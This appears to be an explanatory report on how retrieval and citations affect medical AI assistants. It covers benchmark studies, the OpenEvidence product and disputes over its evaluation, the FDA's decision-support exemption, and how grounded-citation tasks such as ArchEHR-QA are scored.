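Evidence filtering removes bad passages before they reach the answering model. The team trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' judgments to classify passages by whether they contain evidence needed for a question. This filter checks the top 256 search results, and the answering model receives up to 32 that pass. If none pass, the model answers without evidence. The filter is far from reliable, but its F1 score of 0.62 was higher than the 0.44 that GPT-4o reached without such training. A score of 1 would mean that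 the filter kept every relevant passage and no others.

Nine models each answered 2,374 questions from five public sets of medical exam questions. The table lists the models by their scores without retrieval, from lowest to highest.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
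| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models. Adding reformulation and filtering improved on ordinary retrieval for all nine, but Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 still scored highest with no retrieval. For Llama-3.1-8B, reformulation alone raised the score by 4.8 points and filtering alone by 3.9.

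Four of the models also answered one multiple-choice question about the diagnosis or next step for each of 1,278 clinical cases from the JAMA journals. The repairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 55.1% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 73.2% to 75.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without retrieval, 80.4% with ordinary retrieval and 84.4% with the repairs. Its 5-point loss with ordinary retrieval is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1-point loss that remained after the repairs could be.

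The last test used 2,019 records of hospital dermatology consultations, which are private and so cannot have been in any training data. The models read the notes up to the dermatologist's assessment, then listed possible diagnoses. With the repairs, the first diagnosis was correct 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval for Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.3 points more often for Llama-3.1-70B. Hospital rules barred using the records with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so it is unknown whether a strong commercial model would have gained anything.

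Dermatologists also reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's lists for 40 of these patients without knowing which method had produced each list. With the repairs, at least one of the top three diagnoses was appropriate for 85% of patients, compared with 72.5% without retrieval. But all three methods missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

The repairs did not make the evidence trustworthy either. On a sample of 27 JAMA cases, experts found that 36.3% of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited were still irrelevant. The repaired search found no relevant passages in its top eight for six cases, compared with five for the ordinary search. In one case about a sick child, the model first guessed parvovirus B19 infection, so the search looked for parvovirus and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne disease. Reformulation carries this risk in general, because a search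 that starts from the model's own answer tends to return passages that agree with it. Citing those passages then makes the answer look independently supported.

### Why the strongest models gained nothing

Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models already know most of what the passages contain, so relevant passages add little while irrelevant ones can still mislead. Simple arithmetic shows how far this goes. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly without retrieval. Retrieval corrects a fraction *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction *b* of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

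*f*(1 − *p*) − *bp*.

As *p* rises, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If *f* were 10% and *b* were 5% for every model, ordinary retrieval would raise Llama-3.1-8B's exam score by 1.9 points and lower GPT-5.4's by 2.4. The measured changes were +2.1 and −2.6. The two rates are invented to fit the results, but they show that retrieval could lower the strong models' scores even if those models were no worse at using passages, because they have more right answers to spoil. To leave GPT-5.4's score on the JAMA cases unchanged, retrieval would have to correct wrong answers at nearly six times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

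Other research also shows that bad passages can make answers worse. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. They then selected 100 yes-no-maybe questions about research findings for which a model judge rated the retrieved passages sufficient. Llama-3.1-70B scored 41% without passages and 66% with passages found by keyword search, but only 26% when the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents. Qwen2.5-72B did not benefit from the good passages, scoring 38% without them and 35% with them. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 questions, but the effect of the unrelated documents was large for nearly every model and search method.

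Whether retrieval appears to help or harm the same model can also depend on the model's score without it. On multiple-choice questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that retrieval lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 82.8% to between 77% and 81%, depending on the collection searched, whereas Kim and colleagues found a small gain. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the model scored 80.8% without retrieval in one study and 52.8% in the other. Sampling different questions cannot explain a 28-point gap, so the set-ups must have differed in some other way, and neither study's result should be treated as the fixed effect of retrieval on this model.

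Two studies of other tasks also found that retrieval helped stronger models less. *MAM-AI*, an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, searches medical guidelines on the device itself. It was tested with a score from HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria by doctors. According to *MAM-AI* (2026), retrieved passages lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. In *Korean Medical Consultation With Open-Weight Large Language Models*, plain retrieval did not significantly help any of the five models. Restricting the search by labels attached to the documents helped all of them except the largest.

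By contrast, *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that retrieval from textbooks significantly improved performance on US licensing questions. Its best system also rewrote the query and re-ranked the results with a second model, so it resembles the repaired version of Kim and colleagues' system more than the ordinary one. The two studies disagree about specialised models. The textbook study found that medical models used the evidence better than general ones, but in Kim and colleagues' tests, MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, gained no more than general models of similar strength.

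These results mean that retrieval may not improve the accuracy of answers about established medicine when an assistant is built on a model as strong as GPT-5.4, and that a careless search will reduce it. This may partly explain why general models have beaten some specialised medical products on benchmarks. The results don't show that such assistants should stop searching, because Kim and colleagues tested only a single round of search and used a small model to filter what a much stronger one could read. GPT-5.4 might do better if it ran several searches and judged the results itself. The test also favoured stored knowledge, because exam questions and published cases cover settled medicine, which models learn in training. Excluding the few test items that models could recite made little difference, but a model can know the medicine behind a case without having memorised the text.

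### When the model does not already know the answer

Retrieval should help most with facts that are new, local or rare. A Google Research team working with the medical publisher BMJ tested this on Gemini models in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). The team turned articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, into 3,200 short cases. The models wrote an open-ended plan for each case, and a model judge scored whether the plan followed the article's recommendations. On 200 plans, the judge gave the same score as doctors 89% of the time.

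Web search raised the average score of seven Gemini models by only 0.8 points. The team then wrote 630 cases about recommendations that had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Without evidence, the models followed the new recommendation 70.9% of the time. Web search raised this by 4.6 points, and supplying the revised article raised it by 15.0. Search also helped on cases where American and international advice differ, but only when the international advice applied. It added 4.2 points there and nothing when the American advice applied, presumably because the models had learned mostly American medicine.

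Strong models clearly can use the right evidence when it comes in a convenient form. On the main set of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.1% with no evidence and 96.2% with the relevant section of the right article, which closes over three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. That gain is an upper limit, because the team wrote the marking criteria from the same articles the model was given. The smaller Gemini models gained little from web search, while all the larger ones improved, which contrasts with Kim and colleagues' results. Weak models have more to learn from a search, but they may also be less able to find the useful part of what it returns.

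When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to choose up to five articles from a list of 354 titles, it found the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions, where the disease was usually known, but for only 56.1% of questions that asked for possible diagnoses. Complete articles helped every model less than short sections from them did. A full article covers many kinds of patient, so the model has to separate the advice that applies to this patient from the advice for others.

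A collection may also lack the answer. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, retrieval from HIV guidelines slightly lowered the scores of both models that used it. The researchers then removed the questions for which a model had responded that the guidelines lacked the necessary information. Among the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the complex ones but still worsened its answers to the simple ones. Removing questions based on the models' responses somewhat favors retrieval, but the result fits the idea that retrieved passages help when a model's stored knowledge is insufficient.

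*Med-Agentic* (2026), a paper mainly about a system for interpreting medical images, provides the clearest sign that retrieved text itself can produce the gain. Before seeing any model's output, two clinicians picked 150 cases that required outside knowledge. On these cases, a comparison system that retrieved guidelines scored 11.4 points higher than Med-Agentic without guidelines. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the evidence, although shuffling should have left it intact if it came merely from a longer input. Adding retrieval to Med-Agentic raised its score on the same cases from 47.3% to 63.3%.

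Search tools do not always help models answer questions about current guidelines. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5 answered 79.7% of questions about up-to-date recommendations correctly without search. One set of search tools raised this to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues supplied updated guidelines directly and found that models could still answer incorrectly. Telling one small model to prioritize the revised text made it repeat outdated advice slightly less often, but did not significantly improve its full use of the revision.

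When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave the models the superseded version of an article, all seven scored well below their results with no evidence. The answers depended on the supplied text, as a doctor would want if the search were good. But some models that gave the new recommendation without evidence switched to the older one when given the superseded version. The same could happen with a web search, which can return old pages alongside new ones.

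## OpenEvidence: a medical assistant used by hundreds of thousands of clinicians

Kim and colleagues built their own system, so they could count the relevant passages and rerun each model without them. Clinicians mostly use finished products, which outsiders cannot test this way. One of the most popular in the United States is OpenEvidence, an assistant from a company of the same name. A doctor types a question in ordinary language and gets a short, cited answer within seconds. According to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, Daniel Nadler, now the chief executive, and Zachary Ziegler founded the company in 2021. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), an article for the health news outlet STAT, reports that the company had a valuation of $12 billion by July 2026.

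### What the company has made public

Clinicians sign up with the number that the US government issues to licensed providers. The core product is free, and advertising by drug and device companies pays for it, as Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) explains. The company licenses text from journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. The assistant searches 35 million peer-reviewed items, according to the market research firm EMARKETER.

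The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, but few details of its design are public. Outsiders don't know which passages the model receives for a given question, or whether the software picks its citations before or after it writes a sentence. The order matters because a citation picked afterwards could be a post-rationalization.

In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) describes every answer as sourced, cited and grounded in the medical literature. According to EMARKETER, the company also says that the assistant does not hallucinate and will not answer without concrete evidence. The last claim is about evidence dependence, because a system that met it would stop answering if someone removed its evidence.

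In July 2026 the company added EvidenceGrade, which gives each answer a letter grade based on the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. According to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), it applies GRADE, a standard framework for rating medical evidence. The grade helps readers tell a large trial from a case report. But an answer written from stored knowledge and then matched to a large trial would presumably get a good grade too.

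The product is also moving from individual doctors to whole hospitals. In December 2026 the company began offering US hospitals free integration with their electronic record systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

### Who asks, and about what

The first large study of how clinicians use the assistant appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026 and covered the period from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026. In that time, 952,008 clinicians in the United States, more than half of them physicians, asked the assistant about 271 million questions, or roughly 285 each. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

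A language model sorted the questions by purpose, and 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management and 13.9% were about diagnosis, so exam questions that ask for a diagnosis represent the real workload poorly. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 35 to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of patient. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the assistant most, relative to their numbers.

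Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to the company. These ties would be more worrying if the study had judged the product's quality, but it measured only use, not whether the answers were right or patients did better. Still, outsiders would need the company's cooperation to check the counts, because the platform is private.

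### Two comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared OpenEvidence with general language models. The first group, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, found that the general models performed better. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which could all search the web, with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a subscription assistant from the owner of the UpToDate reference work.

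On 500 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. Gemini's lead over both medical tools was wider on 500 prompts from HealthBench. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* lists scores of 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini, 77.0% for Claude, 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate.

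The third test used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT during their work. Three physicians from a group of 12 scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24, about the same as the AI summaries in Google's search results (3.27). UpToDate averaged 3.17.

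OpenEvidence scored lowest of all on clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this explanation. Of the 52 faults recorded for OpenEvidence, 13 were disorganisation, 15 were missing clinical content, 12 were omissions that affected safety, and only four were factual errors. These counts are rough because comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards. Rates of harmful content and hallucination did not differ significantly between the systems.

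*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found OpenEvidence ahead of the systems it was compared with. The study used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence itself, lightly reworded to remove identifying details. Each of 149 physicians saw pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty and, on each of five measures, chose the better answer or a tie. The main result was each system's win difference, the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost.

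OpenEvidence's win difference was 25 points for accuracy, 26 for ease of verification, 30 for clinical usefulness, 31 for completeness and 39 for source quality. No other system had a positive score on all five. But many comparisons were close. Against GPT-5.5, its weakest rival, OpenEvidence won 45% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 15%, and the rest were ties. When the researchers counted only the answers that physicians rated "much better", OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy shrank from 25 points to 10.

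| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, asked of a hospital's internal GPT | 620, asked of OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Grading | Each answer scored from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version for real questions | February 2026 | June 2026 |
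| Who ran the grading | The researchers | OpenEvidence |
| Ahead on real questions | General models | OpenEvidence |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in the first study and lost to it in the second, so the use of newer general models can't explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but it has no public version numbers, so nobody outside the company can say what changed.

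The source of the questions probably matters too. Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while those in the other study were far longer. Yet the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are each a single sentence or less. They also tested 187 HealthBench questions, where OpenEvidence still led by 14 points on accuracy. Vishwanath and colleagues had found it well behind on questions from the same collection. So whether the questions came from GPT's users or OpenEvidence's users cannot fully explain the different results. The remaining differences are how answers were graded, which HealthBench questions were sampled and when OpenEvidence was tested. The NYU team had collected OpenEvidence's answers to the two public question sets in September 2025, five months before they tested the general models.

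Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which probably contributed to its last place. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 36 points when its answer was longer, and still led by 17 points when its answer was shorter.

A third comparison also favored the clinical products. The ARISE research network used more than 1,000 questions from real consultations sent to specialists to build a test called NOHARM, and rated how much harm each possible recommendation could do. Palmer reports that four clinical assistants, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6% for general models. In most of these errors, the system left out critical advice.

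The results don't support a general ranking. OpenEvidence seems competitive with strong general models, but its position depends on the questions and the grading method. This assessment may be out of date, because the company released three new production models in September 2026, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

### Objections from reviewers and from the company

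An earlier version of the NYU study, which Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) posted as *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used only the two public question sets. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* pointed out that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only judge, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 had come first. The public questions might also have been in the general models' training data. The general models answered through a programming interface (API), which lets researchers submit questions automatically, while the clinical products answered through their websites, with hidden instructions and possible limits on length.

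Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 private questions and the physicians' ratings of the answers. They also replaced the single judge for HealthBench with a majority vote of the three models they were testing, so each model helped grade its own answers. After a second round of review, they agreed that readers should treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

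The researchers conceded less on the other points. The clinical products had no public API, so they had to type in each question. They refused to equalise the length and format of answers because both affect clarity and doctors encounter them in practice. The reviewer also noted that the study did not compare citation quality, which the researchers listed as a limitation. This is a large gap because citations are a main selling point of clinical assistants.

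*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence sent the journal a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology. Nadler argued that the study compared models that had the test answers in their training data with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out. This is a reasonable objection to the results on MedQA and HealthBench, but it can't explain the results on private questions. The company's position on MedQA has shifted. Nadler told STAT in July that the company rejected the premise of such tests, but in September it announced that a new model, Darwin, had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA.

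Another problem with HealthBench, according to Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, is that model judges tend to reward answers that resemble their own. Feng and colleagues found some support for this. When they had the three general models grade the same pairs as the physicians, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers on accuracy and usefulness. But the model judges generally ranked OpenEvidence best of the four, as the physicians did, so resemblance alone doesn't guarantee that the general models will win.

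OpenEvidence complained that the NYU team had not explained how it selected the private questions. It also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for API access to power a competing assistant and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. The allegation is not evidence that the physicians graded unfairly, since they didn't know which system had written which answer. The selection of questions is harder to check because the team published its scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set.

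Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, but OpenEvidence was much more involved in their study. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared. The next day the company began emailing 12,000 physicians. It supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the respondents. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation, and they may differ from those who did not.

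None of the study's authors works for OpenEvidence, although Anupam Jena also co-wrote the *JAMA* usage study with company employees. Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and familiarity seems to have helped the product somewhat, since its lead on accuracy was 34 points among users and 23 among non-users. It is difficult to attribute the whole lead to habit or loyalty, because non-users also rated the product higher on accuracy.

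### Real references, sometimes misread

None of these comparisons checked whether OpenEvidence's citations support the statements they accompany. An audit of 4,979 references found no confirmed fabrications, but the auditors did not test for this support either. SourceCheckup measures it, which is a stricter test than checking that a reference is genuine.

In the anesthesiology study by Li and colleagues, human raters who read the sources failed about one in eight OpenEvidence citations. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that the assistant did best on structured questions that guidelines cover. In more complex cases, its accuracy varied, and it sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. The review also found that the assistant's answers often reinforced what clinicians already intended to do.

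Pharmacy researchers in Wisconsin found similar problems in answers to questions about medicines, including a dangerously high dose and misread research, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). These examples show that errors occur, but not how often. With hundreds of thousands of users, even a low error rate would affect many decisions.

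When an assistant gives an accurate reference but makes a claim the paper doesn't support, the error has at least two possible causes. The model may have used the passage and misinterpreted it, or it may have written the claim from stored knowledge and attached a paper on the same subject that doesn't quite say the same thing. The first problem calls for a model that interprets text more accurately, and the second for one that relies more on the text it retrieves.

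### Would the answers change with the evidence?

None of the evaluations described here removed or altered the evidence behind an OpenEvidence answer. Doing so would be the most direct test of the company's claim that its answers are grounded in the literature. Without that test, this research does not show how much the answers depend on the evidence.

High scores don't show that OpenEvidence uses the sources it cites. Kim and colleagues' tests showed that GPT-5.4 can answer most exam questions without retrieved passages. If a similarly strong model writes OpenEvidence's answers, it could often be right without using its sources. The comparisons with general models can't separate the effect of the retrieved sources from that of the model's own knowledge, because each product combines its own model, search and instructions.

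Refusal rates give a small clue about whether OpenEvidence relies on the evidence it finds. On the 100 NYU questions, it declined to answer at most 3%, compared with 19% for UpToDate Expert AI. If OpenEvidence answers only when it has concrete evidence, its search must have found such evidence for nearly every question. That is possible with 35 million items to search, but the ordinary search used by Kim and colleagues found nothing relevant for 31% of their questions. Another explanation is that OpenEvidence answers from stored knowledge when its search fails. Blocking the relevant papers and asking the questions again could distinguish between these explanations.

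The company controls the search, so it could easily run this test, then repeat it with the main findings reversed. The 620 questions that Feng and colleagues released would make a good starting set.

Outsiders have fewer options. They could ask the same question before and after a guideline changes or a journal retracts a trial, and check whether the answer changes to match. This test would be rough, because the company might update its model between the two tries. API access would at least let them repeat each question often enough to separate a real change from random variation. Nadler told Palmer that the company will grant access case by case, and only where it can advise researchers on how to conduct the study.

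### A legal rule about reviewing the basis

Whether a citation reflects the reason for an answer also matters for US regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
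- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient data, published studies or guidelines.
- It supports health professionals with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, or gives them such recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

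In 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's logic and the data behind it. By January 2026 the agency had signalled looser oversight of some decision-support software, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026). STAT reports that the FDA does not regulate clinical language models such as OpenEvidence.

Links to the original papers seem to meet the fourth condition, but if the model didn't use those papers, whether they do depends on what "basis" means. It could mean a justification that a competent professional can assess. A cardiologist can open the cited trial and decide whether it justifies a beta-blocker without knowing how the software arrived at its answer. "Basis" could also mean whatever produced the recommendation. In that case, if the software wrote its answer from stored knowledge and then found a trial that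 agreed, a cardiologist who reviews the trial hasn't reviewed the basis.

The first interpretation fits the rule's purpose reasonably well because it leaves the decision with the professional. It works when one source settles the question, but much less well when the evidence conflicts, as in the dispute over beta-blockers. A doctor who opened the one trial the assistant cited could confirm that it supports the answer without learning of the conflicting trial.

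A citation that supports a claim but that the assistant didn't use can therefore serve the rule's purpose for that claim and still defeat it for the overall decision. A clinician who reads the cited paper can see whether the assistant misread it, but not which other papers are missing. A specialist might notice the omission, but the *JAMA* study suggests that the person asking often doesn't specialize in the field.

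### What citations do to a reader's judgment

Independent review also requires someone to open the source. The survey by Feng and colleagues included a relevant experiment, although they designed it for another purpose. They randomly assigned about a third of the physicians to see the answers with citations and the rest to see only the text. The table gives OpenEvidence's win difference in each group.

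| Measure | Text alone | Text with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25 points | 36 points |
| Clinical usefulness | 30 points | 46 points |
| Completeness | 31 points | 52 points |
| Source quality | 39 points | 59 points |
| Ease of verification | 26 points | 60 points |

Citations ought to affect the last two measures. But the wording of the answers was the same for both groups, so their accuracy and completeness could not have changed. OpenEvidence's advantage in accuracy and completeness grew anyway. The increase for accuracy is barely statistically significant, while the increase for completeness is clearer.

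The physicians probably didn't read many of the cited papers, since the median time to compare two answers on all five measures was 127 seconds across the study. A list of respected journals may have made the answers seem more accurate and thorough. That can be a sensible inference, because a claim with a good source is more likely to be true than one without. The citations may also have helped some physicians recognise OpenEvidence, which is why the researchers treated this version as secondary.

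The physicians who saw only text also rated source quality, and still put OpenEvidence 39 points ahead. They could have judged the guidelines that some answers name in the text, but they can't have judged whether the sources supported the statements.

This experiment doesn't show that citations increase trust in wrong answers, because the researchers did not vary whether the answers were right. A direct test would give doctors correct and incorrect answers, randomly attach supporting, irrelevant or no citations, and record which links the doctors open. The risk is plausible, and the editorial published with the *JAMA* study warned readers not to mistake a citation for validation, according to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026). A reference does not guarantee that the assistant interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

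Doctors don't follow every recommendation an assistant makes. In a trial within the NOHARM study, physicians who used GPT-5.4 performed better on the safety test, but they would have gained more if they hadn't often ignored good advice. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to general models partly because it gives references, told Spichak that following its every recommendation would be "crazy". Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research center, uses it for simple lookups such as a drug dose and turns to a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Dose lookups may still be risky, since the errors that the Wisconsin researchers found included a dangerously high dose.

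OpenEvidence says its users learn how far to trust it by starting with questions they can already answer and then branching out. This is a sensible way to detect a generally unreliable assistant, but it could miss one that ignores its sources. Doctors tend to know the answers to settled questions in their own field, which are also the questions a model can most easily answer from stored knowledge. The doctor would then rely on the assistant for a new drug or an unfamiliar specialty, where the answer is more likely to depend on the source and the doctor is less able to tell whether the assistant used it.

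## Answering questions from a patient's own record

Outsiders can't change what OpenEvidence retrieves, but when a question is about one patient, researchers can give the model the evidence directly, such as a few paragraphs of hospital notes or a table of measurements. They then know exactly what the model received and can edit it.

### Forum questions and hospital notes

In one case from ArchEHR-QA, a test set from the US National Library of Medicine, someone writes that their 88-year-old mother went to hospital after hitting her head, and asks whether the antibiotics she received there were necessary. The system being tested gets this message, a clinician's shorter version of the question, and a hospital note excerpt with numbered sentences. It has to answer in at most 75 words and cite the sentences that support the answer.

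*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) pairs questions from a health forum with other patients' notes from MIMIC, a database of de-identified records from one hospital, because no public dataset contains both patients' questions and the same patients' records. For each forum post about a hospital stay, a keyword search returned ten discharge summaries, and the two researchers kept those that could help answer the question. They then made small changes to the post so that its details matched the note. This produced 134 cases, 104 from intensive care and 30 from emergency departments. Because the researchers chose notes that fit the questions, the cases are probably of little use for testing what a system does when the record has no answer.

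Every sentence in an excerpt is labelled essential, supplementary or not relevant. An answer must use the essential sentences, may use the supplementary ones, and should not cite the rest. The researchers assigned the labels, clinicians they hired reviewed them, and Demner-Fushman, who is a doctor, reviewed them again. The clinicians changed 797 of the 3,450 labels, and the second review changed another 576. In both reviews, the most common change was from essential to supplementary, so competent readers often disagree about which facts an answer needs. The average excerpt has 26 sentences, of which between six and seven are essential. The researchers had already cut the paragraphs with nothing relevant in them, which makes the task much easier than searching a whole record.

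### What the score measures

Half of the overall score, called factuality, compares the cited sentences with the essential ones. Precision is the share of cited sentences that are essential, and recall is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The other half, called relevance, averages six measures of how closely the answer resembles a reference text, such as a clinician's answer.

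*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) includes a case that shows how factuality is scored. A patient with a bile duct blocked by sludge asks whether medication could have cleared it without ERCP, a procedure in which doctors reach the duct with a tube passed through the mouth. Sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 of the note are essential, and a sample answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. Two of the four cited sentences are essential, so precision is 50%. The answer cites two of the four essential sentences, so recall is also 50%, which makes F1 50%.

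The calculation uses only the sentence numbers, not the claims attached to them. The sample answer cites sentence 1 for the claim that medication alone may not clear the blockage. Sentence 1 reports that doctors placed a stent, a small tube that keeps the duct open, and doesn't mention medication. The claim is medically reasonable, but it must have come from stored knowledge, and the citation still counts as correct.

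Llama 4 failed more clearly in the case of the 88-year-old mother. Its answer had one of the model's best factuality scores and cited sentences 5 and 6, the same two the clinician's answer cited. It correctly said the antibiotics were for pneumonia, but added that a chest X-ray had shown low oxygen levels. An X-ray can't measure oxygen. According to the note, doctors ordered the X-ray because her oxygen was low.

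The 2025 ArchEHR-QA rules allow sentences with no supporting citation, and the evaluation may ignore them, so the factuality score may not cover uncited statements.

### Citing before, during or after the answer

Soni and Demner-Fushman tested three ways of producing a cited answer on 100 of the cases. In the first, the model writes the answer and the citations together. In the second, it writes the answer first and adds citations in a separate step. In the third, a small program first selects the note sentences closest in meaning to the question, and the model writes its answer from those alone. The table gives F1 for the essential sentences.

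| Method | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and citations together | 43.7% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| Answer, then citations | 47.7% | 51.8% | 47.7% |
| Selected sentences, then answer | 40.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

All three models scored best when they answered first and added citations afterwards, mainly because they then cited more sentences. Compared with citing as it wrote, Mixtral's recall rose from 33% to 46%, while its precision fell from 58% to 50%. These models are old. A program that copied the most similar sentences, without using a language model, scored 46.2%, which was higher than two of the three models scored when citing as they wrote.

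The highest-scoring order, in which the model answers first and cites afterwards, is also the most prone to post-rationalization. The model had the note while it wrote, so the answer may well rest on it, but the citations come from a later search for sentences that fit the answer. When the evidence is chosen first, any fact that the answer takes from the note must come from the selected sentences, because the model never saw the others. The poor result for this order doesn't count against choosing evidence first in general, because the program that selected the sentences judged only similarity of meaning, and the model could not recover an essential sentence if the program dropped it.

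Selecting evidence before writing the answer has worked well when models do the selecting. In the 2025 competition, 29 teams submitted 75 systems, and 20 of the 24 teams that described their methods selected evidence first. The winning team, LAMAR, used a language model to pick the sentences, guided by examples generated by another model. LAMAR reached an F1 of 58.8%.

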